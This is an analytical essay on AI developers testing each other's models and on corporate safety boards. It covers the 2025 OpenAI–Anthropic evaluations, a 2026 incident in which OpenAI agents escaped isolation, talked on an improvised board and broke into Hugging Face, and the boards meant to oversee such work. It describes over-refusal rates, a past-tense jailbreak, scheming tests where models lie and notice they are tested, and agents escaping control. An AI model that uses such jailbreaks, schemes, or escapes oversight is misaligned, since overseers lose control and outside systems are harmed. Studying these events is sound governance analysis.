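OpenAI tested how often the models hallucinate, or confidently state something false, by asking them for facts about real people and short answers to obscure questions, without web search. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which is the most quoted figure from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more errors. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also hallucinated more.

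This does not mean that o3 knew more. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer. If one tries 30 questions out of 100, it gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other tries all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Refusing more questions did not always make the remaining answers accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of questions about music and entertainment and got only a quarter of the rest right.

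Each company therefore found that the other's models refused too much. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests in dangerous-looking situations, while OpenAI counted refusals of factual questions. Since the result depended on the choice of test, a reader who saw only one report would have been misled about which company's models were reluctant to help.

Automatic scoring put Claude slightly behind o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. The test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable to questions reworded in the past tense. It would refuse to give the most effective tactics for promoting racism, but it would describe the tactics that had worked "in the past". OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from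 mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to get around laws against discrimination. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

Claude did well when a user's request conflicted with the model's standing instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on the simpler of two tests for guarding a secret. In another test, the models had to tutor maths by giving hints but never the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, so reasoning did not guarantee that a model would follow its instructions.

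OpenAI's last set of tests looked for scheming, in which a model takes an action it should not and then lies about it. OpenAI ran each model through 13 scenarios 100 times. In one, the model could get access to a restricted tool only by promising never to use it, and later had a strong reason to break the promise. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly. OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, which should have favoured Claude, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

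Both companies avoided exact comparisons, and OpenAI added that it was "not appropriate to draw sweeping claims" from the results.

### The design as evidence of independence

Each company kept its decision independence in the exercise. Neither needed the other's approval to release a model, and each decided for itself how to respond to the faults the other had found. Publication independence is less certain. Both reports appeared and both contained unwelcome findings, but the companies have not published the terms they agreed beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether either could have blocked the other's report.

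Judgement independence is harder to assess. A company that chooses its own tests and writes its own report can leave out tests or results that would embarrass its partner. A referee with a list of the planned tests could have checked for both kinds of omission. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such referee, so the reports can show that the companies were willing to publish some unfavourable results, but not that they published all of them.

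The stakes were also low because every model in the exercise was already on sale, so no finding could delay a launch. By August 27, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and it repeatedly noted in its report that the new model was much better at avoiding the faults in question. Anthropic similarly reported significant progress on misuse with Claude Opus 4.1. A harsh finding does little harm to a company that has already improved on the model, which makes honesty easier. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of what either company would write about a rival's flagship model a week before launch.

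An outsider can now do much of this work without a partner. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, runs a public tracker of risks in models from many developers. It funds these assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In a recent test of 25 scenarios, it measured how often models cheated to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. None of these companies was evaluating Gray Swan in return. Gray Swan does have commercial ties to Nvidia, with which it developed 12 new safety tests, but an Nvidia model still ranked among the worst for cheating.

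### Mutual leniency

Two companies that test each other can drift into mutual leniency, each softening its report because it wants a soft report back. Suppose that when Alder or Birch, the imaginary developers from earlier sections, publishes a harsh report on the other, it gains business worth 2 and the other loses business worth 5. If both publish on the same day without seeing each other's drafts, each gains 2 by being harsh, whatever the other does. Both are therefore harsh, and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had been mild.

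Now suppose they exchange drafts and can still revise them. Alder will lose 3 if it sends a harsh draft, because Birch will toughen its own, but will lose nothing if both drafts are mild. Both companies now do better by staying mild, and neither has to propose a deal. Exchanging drafts helps each side catch the other's mistakes, but it also lets each retaliate before publication. A plan to repeat the exercise every year has the same effect, because either company can retaliate in the next round.

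Leniency of this kind would be most likely to affect which tests a company runs, how strongly it words a result and whether the result appears in the summary, so readers of the 2025 reports can look for it there. It would seldom produce false numbers, because somebody might expose them by rerunning a test.

Much of the two reports' content is evidence against leniency. Anthropic described GPT-4.1 explaining how to prepare a biological weapon, and its opening summary named GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as models that caused concern. OpenAI included the 70 percent refusal rate in its summary. Companies that had tacitly agreed to go easy on each other would have had little reason to make these findings so prominent.

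Anthropic's opening summary is more favorable to OpenAI than some of the evidence in the report. It rates both o3 and o4-mini as aligned "as well or better than our own models overall". The detailed section on the auditing experiment applies that rating only to o3 and groups o4-mini with the GPT models as worse on many measures. In another experiment, where a Claude model searched for weaknesses without a list of scenarios, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. The discrepancy may reflect leniency, or only the loose wording common in summaries.

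Anthropic also ran its own models without extended reasoning in the main experiment, while o3 and o4-mini reasoned as usual. This may have made OpenAI's models look better, although the awkward tool format had the opposite effect. OpenAI attributed most of Claude's deficit on jailbreaks to its own grader, which could reflect either careful work or generosity. The examples it published are convincing, but an outsider would need the full set of answers and grades to check the conclusion.

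The reports make it unlikely that the companies agreed, even tacitly, to hide serious faults they had found. They cannot rule out that the companies went easier on each other in smaller ways, because nobody outside knows which tests they considered and did not run. The reports also show that harshness toward a competitor was not the main problem, since neither company ranked itself clearly above the other, although each had a commercial reason to do so.

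### The access dispute of summer 2025

On August 1, 2025, before the companies had published their reports, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access over a use of Claude outside the joint tests. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. He called this a direct violation of Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing services or train competing models.

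OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, replied that companies routinely evaluate other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety. She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic objected to product development, OpenAI defended evaluation, and the same API can serve both. OpenAI could use one set of coding problems to test whether Claude writes dangerous software and to measure how far GPT-5 must improve to beat it. Outsiders don't have the usage records that would show which purpose mattered more. Anthropic controlled the access, so in practice it decided what counted as legitimate testing.

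The dispute does not seem to have harmed the joint tests. SQ Magazine noted that the collaboration went ahead despite the tensions, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who helped to arrange it, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated. OpenAI's report, published almost four weeks after the news of the cut-off, thanked Anthropic's researchers and credited Claude where it had done well. That is some evidence that a safety team can judge fairly during a commercial dispute. But the testing was over by early July, so OpenAI no longer needed access to complete it. A team partway through a long series of tests would have more reason to worry about offending the company that controls its access.

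### The unsigned contract of 2026

Researchers at both companies wanted to repeat the exercise, but Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing because of the work involved. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers. In 2026 the two companies nevertheless discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models.

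The Information reported the planned tests in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on September 21, 2026. Among other outlets, Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 gives the fullest account of the terms in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. The companies and their lawyers had discussed the plan earlier in the year. All of these details come from one unnamed person, and neither company commented.

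Other outlets disagreed about what had happened since. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) described ongoing talks. Three days after the original story, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

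The claim that talks were continuing probably came from careless retelling. Both outlets that made it cited The Information, whose headline described the near-deal as a past event. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news flash, shows how easily this can happen, since its headline describes current talks but its text describes discussions earlier in the year. Some readers may also have confused the contract with the companies' wider safety talks with Google DeepMind, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported a few days before the contract story.

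The claim that the deal died is no better supported. Ehsan took it from a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which summarised other reporting. 聯合新聞網 and AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* both cited The Information as reporting that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement. AzerNEWS specified that it was unclear whether they had done so before OpenAI's security incidents, which included the attack on Hugging Face in July. On this evidence, the companies negotiated seriously in the first part of 2026 and came close to a deal. It is unknown whether they signed it, dropped it or left it unfinished, and neither appears to have announced a signed agreement.

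A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would improve on the 2025 exercise, because neither company could retaliate for a harsh report by cutting off API access. But the reported terms leave out unreleased models, which was also the main weakness of the 2025 exercise. Testers could still warn the public about a product, but too late to give its maker a reason to delay the release. The press accounts also mention no referee and no duty to publish, and without such a duty the companies could keep the results private.

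Whether the promise not to keep data helps or hurts depends on its wording. If the maker of a model must delete the tester's questions, it cannot train the model to pass them, and the test stays useful. If the tester must delete the model's answers, it cannot use them for distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one), but it also has no transcripts to support its findings. Anthropic's 2025 report is persuasive largely because it quotes conversations at length. A better clause would forbid training on the answers while letting a third party store them.

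Legal liability may explain why companies hesitate over such contracts. Elon Musk, who proposed similar tests at a conference, argued that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, its liability "would be enormous". He expected this risk to make the tests work, because companies would take the warnings seriously. Ehsan argued that it would instead discourage companies from joining, because a company that volunteers creates written evidence against itself. Both effects are plausible, and a developer that had signed might fix more faults even as its lawyers urged it not to renew.

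Liability could also encourage mutual leniency. If a written warning might end up in court, testers may prefer to raise a serious fault by phone, or describe it too vaguely to count as a warning. Requiring every developer to accept outside tests would remove the advantage of staying out, but would not by itself make testers candid. Ehsan also warned that two leading companies that certify each other could raise barriers for smaller rivals without making anyone much safer.

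Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would profit if customers came to trust both companies.

### Jointly written papers

Companies that write a paper together take on fewer obligations than companies that test each other. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and chose the one closer to what they wanted. The system trained a second model to predict these choices, then rewarded the robot for behaviour that the model predicted people would prefer. With about 900 choices, the robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. Developers later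 used the same approach to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. The collaboration gave neither company any say over the other's products, and both were free to use the result.

A larger group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. The group argued that reading this text can reveal plans to misbehave, but that new training methods could make this impossible. It asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. Companies did not commit to these steps by letting their staff sign.

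Joint papers have their own problem with independence. Every author must accept the text, so a sentence that embarrasses one company is unlikely to survive, even if nobody has a formal veto. The paper on chains of thought made a general case for monitoring and left open which company's models were easiest to monitor. Six weeks later, OpenAI's report on the joint tests partly answered that question. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this down plainly, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided words for deception even as it deceived. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison and based it on a few artificial scenarios, so someone else needs to confirm the result.

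## Case histories of safety boards

Unlike a joint paper, a safety board with a veto can stop a company from launching a product. A board can bind a company in this way only if five conditions hold:

- A defined trigger sends a model to the board whether or not management wants a review. The trigger might be a test score above a stated level, or any use of the model by the public.
- The board has its own information, so it doesn't depend on the managers whose decision it is reviewing.
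- The board can stop training or release, as well as advise against it.
- Nobody can remove the members, or dissolve the board, because of a decision they dislike.
- The board keeps a record of what it reviewed and decided, and someone outside management can read it.

A gap in one condition can make the others ineffective. Suppose Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers from earlier sections, set up a joint board with a veto over releases. If no trigger obliges Alder to submit a model, the board never gets to use its veto. If Alder must submit the model but writes the only report the board sees, it can leave out the tests that went badly. If Alder can replace its half of the board after a refusal, the members will hesitate to refuse. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the board works or even meets.

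The law doesn't currently require AI developers to meet these conditions, so each company designs its own board. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* proposed requiring AI startups to have a board committee on safety and security, and the signatories of the White House Accord have voluntarily promised a board committee.

### A board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI

The Deployment Safety Board appears to be the only safety board that two frontier developers have shared. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was building its models into products such as Bing, so both companies were releasing the same technology. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, because they expected to need a thorough review before release "well ahead of regulation".

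The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and on paper, a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", when somebody builds it into another product. The review included capability discovery, a search for abilities that nobody had deliberately given the model. The board got its information from the two companies it was reviewing, whose staff prepared documents on the risks they had found and what they had done about them.

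Neither company appears to have published the thresholds, the members' names or the voting rule. The voting rule matters most in a shared board because it determines whether each company could veto the other's releases. Each company had a veto if a release needed the consent of both sides, but not if a tied vote let the release go ahead.

Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of several models that went through the process. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested it for dangerous behaviour. The board may deserve some credit for this long delay. But the companies have not published its decision or any conditions it set, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the board and how much to ordinary product preparation.

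### The test in India

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without their knowledge and well before the model's public release in March 2023. The article summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

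Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested Bing in India without the safety board's review. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. The company soon reversed itself and confirmed that Bing had included some results from an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed the model, but said the board approved the tests later.

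Microsoft's admission settles the main point, since the company had no reason to confess to something it hadn't done. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources or internal papers that outsiders can't inspect.

The case exposes a weakness in the trigger for review. Engineers often test a change on a small share of users before deciding whether to launch it, and a company can honestly regard the test as an experiment rather than a release. But the people in India were using a model that the board had not reviewed. A trigger based on public exposure would have applied to the test, whatever Microsoft called it.

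The case also shows why a shared board's decisions are harder to enforce than those of a company's own board. Microsoft had a working copy of GPT-4 and the servers to run it, so it could deploy the model without OpenAI's help. If The New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI lost control over the first public use of its own model, and the board that might have protected OpenAI did not stop Microsoft. The later approval did little to repair this, because approving a test after the fact teaches both companies that they can skip the review without consequences.

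OpenAI's directors found out late and by accident. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, that an employee told one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Windows Central reported that Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning it, but also that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The episode became one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

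### Disputes over what the board had approved

Two other disputes concern what Altman told his colleagues about the board. Testimony about both became public in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California.

According to Courthouse News, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman once told the company's directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board, when only one had. Hagey gives the same numbers but describes the items as enhancements to GPT-4, and places the episode in the winter of 2022. She writes that another director, Helen Toner, discovered the discrepancy after asking for proof.

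The other dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. According to a press report carried by Sarkari Forms, McCauley called Altman dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and said he had wrongly invoked the legal department. Hagey reports that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got the idea.

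The witnesses had their own interests. McCauley and Toner lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, and Murati went on to found a competing AI company. Murati also had a wider grievance, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). But she and McCauley were under oath, and their accounts of GPT-4 Turbo support each other.

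OpenAI gave its main answer in 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new directors. The company's summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI did not publish the full review. At the trial, its lawyers made a different argument when questioning Rosie Campbell, a former employee. TechCrunch reported that she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. That comparison does not show whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

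The court never decided who was right. David Schizer, Musk's governance expert, said that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and claiming none was necessary, but Piedmont Exedra noted that Schizer was assuming the facts Musk's lawyer hoped to prove. The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026), and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

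Both disputes could have been settled quickly if the safety board had sent OpenAI's directors a list of the models submitted to it, with the date and decision for each. Instead, the directors had to rely on the chief executive, whose product launches the safety board was meant to review. Toner's request for proof shows that evidence existed somewhere, but she had to suspect a problem before she could ask for it.

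The directors' experience is also a warning about security of membership. They used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and many employees objected, he returned after four days, and Toner and McCauley left the board, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* recounts. The two later wrote that "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI will not suffice", even with every advantage. They are hardly neutral, but the events support them on one point, that a company's investors and staff can defeat a board they have no formal power to remove.

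It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Neither company appears to have announced its end or reported a recent decision by it, and their public summary of a revised partnership in October 2025 did not mention it. Microsoft now trains its own large models, so a board with a veto would carry the antitrust risk described earlier. That gives the companies a legal reason to let it lapse.

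### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI does not share its current board with another developer. The directors who took over after Altman's return created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Kolter knows the subject well, but he also co-founded Gray Swan, the security startup whose tracker compares OpenAI's models with competing developers' models.

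The committee's powers grew in 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, but both agreed not to, on conditions. California's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

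Lawyers at two advocacy groups checked OpenAI's compliance in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report published that September. They had campaigned against the restructuring, but they credit OpenAI where they find that it complied. The conditions that affect the committee most are these:

| Condition | What was known by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract or said which actions it covers |
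| It may require safety measures, up to halting a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and may observe meetings of the corporation's board | Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 |
| The corporation gives the nonprofit staff and resources without charge | No dedicated oversight staff are publicly known |
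| On safety and security, the corporation's directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | OpenAI wrote this into its charter; the campaigners doubt that it follows it |

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was expected to play a "pretty active role" under the deal. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that it has done so. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

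This is stronger evidence than anything available on the Deployment Safety Board, because a named person gave it under oath. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could mean two days for paperwork or two months for a repair. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

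Its independence depends partly on who else sits on the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, counts two of 11 directors who serve the nonprofit alone. The other nine owe duties to both the charitable mission and a corporation that is preparing to go public. Not For Private Gain adds that two of them, appointed in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A director in that position could dislike the idea of a costly delay even without fearing dismissal.

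### What triggers the committee's review

OpenAI's main published rules on dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets "High" and "Critical" levels in areas such as cyberattacks. A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on their wording. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not applied the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. According to Fortune (2026), the company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

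OpenAI's interpretation of the rule may have been reasonable, but OpenAI also wanted to release the model. A safety board could have settled the rule's meaning before the launch. OpenAI said the model had completed its "full testing and governance process" but did not say whether the committee had considered the rule's meaning.

The gap was larger at the Critical level, for which OpenAI had intended to write safeguards before any of its models reached it. Not For Private Gain found that the company had classed Astra, its next flagship model, as Critical in cyber capability without first updating the framework. The framework still dated from April 2025, so it also didn't mention the committee's new power to halt a release. OpenAI had announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. Without a written standard, a committee can still refuse a release, but it has no criteria to cite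 when managers say that the safeguards are good enough.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether the committee could learn of a problem in time. OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what followed. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

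Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. It could not have acted on something OpenAI had missed, and the software that reads models' reasoning was not running on those evaluations. But staff knew about the suspicious activity on June 27 and the crash on July 4. A rule requiring every escape from a test environment to be reported to the committee would have given it two chances to intervene.

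Even a well-informed committee might have lacked the power to intervene, because the model was still in testing and a right to halt releases doesn't cover an internal experiment. The committee's right to approve actions "relating to safety and security" could be broad enough to cover one, but confirming that would require seeing the unpublished contract. A board needs authority over training and testing, as well as releases, when models can do harm before release.

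In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Altman announced the decision as the company's own. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quoted him as saying that models were progressing extremely rapidly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber skills to explain the pause. In September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

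The committee's part in these decisions is not public. It may have demanded the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop, but little evidence about whether the committee can force it to.

New monitoring rules gave staff some of the power to stop model activity. Automated systems now check the activity of OpenAI's most capable models, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Part-time directors couldn't decide that fast, so this division of labour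 is sensible, provided that the committee sets the rules and sees the alerts afterwards.

The arrangement leaves the committee dependent on employees who answer to management. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and told ETV Bharat that its research leaders in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Either way, the committee has no known staff of its own to repeat the risk assessments. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the corporation, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part that "ensures safety".

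### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight" even though it knew they were dangerous, broke its internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

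The complaint cites OpenAI's own report to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

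OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, which supports his first point but does not address the allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules.

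The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the corporation and refers to both as "OpenAI". The committee's parent now has a legal interest in defending the conduct that the committee is supposed to judge, and a frank internal finding about the attack could become evidence against both defendants. An auditor would call these advocacy and self-interest threats to the committee's independence.

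No court has ruled on the allegations, and a ruling may never address the committee's role. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he can win without proving what the committee knew. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing is 31 pages long. Bonta is seeking court orders as well as penalties, and an order could require OpenAI to report escapes to someone outside management. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state could also demand the committee's minutes.

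### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took a different approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, increasing over time to a majority, but it does not review models. Its trustees own no stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust selected Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

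The trust therefore influences safety indirectly, through the directors it elects. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they could raise the matter with the directors, and replace the ones they had elected if those directors did nothing. The new directors could then instruct management. The threat of replacement would be powerful in a long disagreement over strategy, but the process would be far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. Anthropic has to notify the trust of some major corporate actions and has promised to consult it on changes to its safety policy, but the trustees do not get a vote when a test result is dangerous.

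The trust's strongest safeguard is its membership. Management can't dismiss a trustee over a decision, and the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this provision as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental design, which is reasonable, but it also means that the trust keeps its powers only while enough investors accept them. Nobody appears to have used the provision.

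The trust, like the rest of the field, has few qualified people to choose from. Christiano was one of its first trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government, and is now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. Two competitors have therefore had the same person in an oversight role, and he knows how each company's directors think about safety. Nothing suggests that he misused anything he had learned.

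### DeepMind's two arrangements

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's members, rules or decisions. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council connected with the purchase, whose only meeting, at SpaceX, included Musk and Google's leaders. Hal Hodson's 2019 article in 1843, The Economist's magazine, describes a more powerful board. His sources said that a contract signed before the purchase gave an ethics board that included all three founders control of any artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most of what people can do).

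The two accounts may describe different bodies, or one body at different times. If Hodson's sources were right, the board had more power to call a halt than OpenAI's committee has, but that power would have begun only when DeepMind built a technology that nobody knew how to define. DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks over giving DeepMind more autonomy, and that a Google council made up mostly of senior executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own research division. There is no public record of the original board objecting.

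In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, to scrutinise its health business's work with British hospitals. The most controversial part of that work was Streams, an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law.

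The panel had a budget to commission its own technical and legal reviews, and it published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. It criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear. In the second report, it was unusually open for a company-appointed panel in treating Alphabet, Google's parent company, as part of the problem. It pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and strengthen its separation from Alphabet.

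In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and the panel came to an end. The company said that a body designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. That explanation is plausible, and there is no evidence that Google wanted to punish the panel. But the panel had warned about DeepMind's closeness to its parent, and the reorganisation that ended the panel brought the two closer. The panel's members had no way to object, because they could report on DeepMind Health only as long as the company wanted them to.

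### The five boards compared

Judging by public information, none of these boards meets all five conditions. The DeepMind Health panel had the best record but no power to stop anything. OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop, but outsiders know about its use of that power only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Deployment Safety Board is the most relevant example for two developers considering a joint board. It had thresholds and a review process, but one partner still gave the public access to a model before the review.

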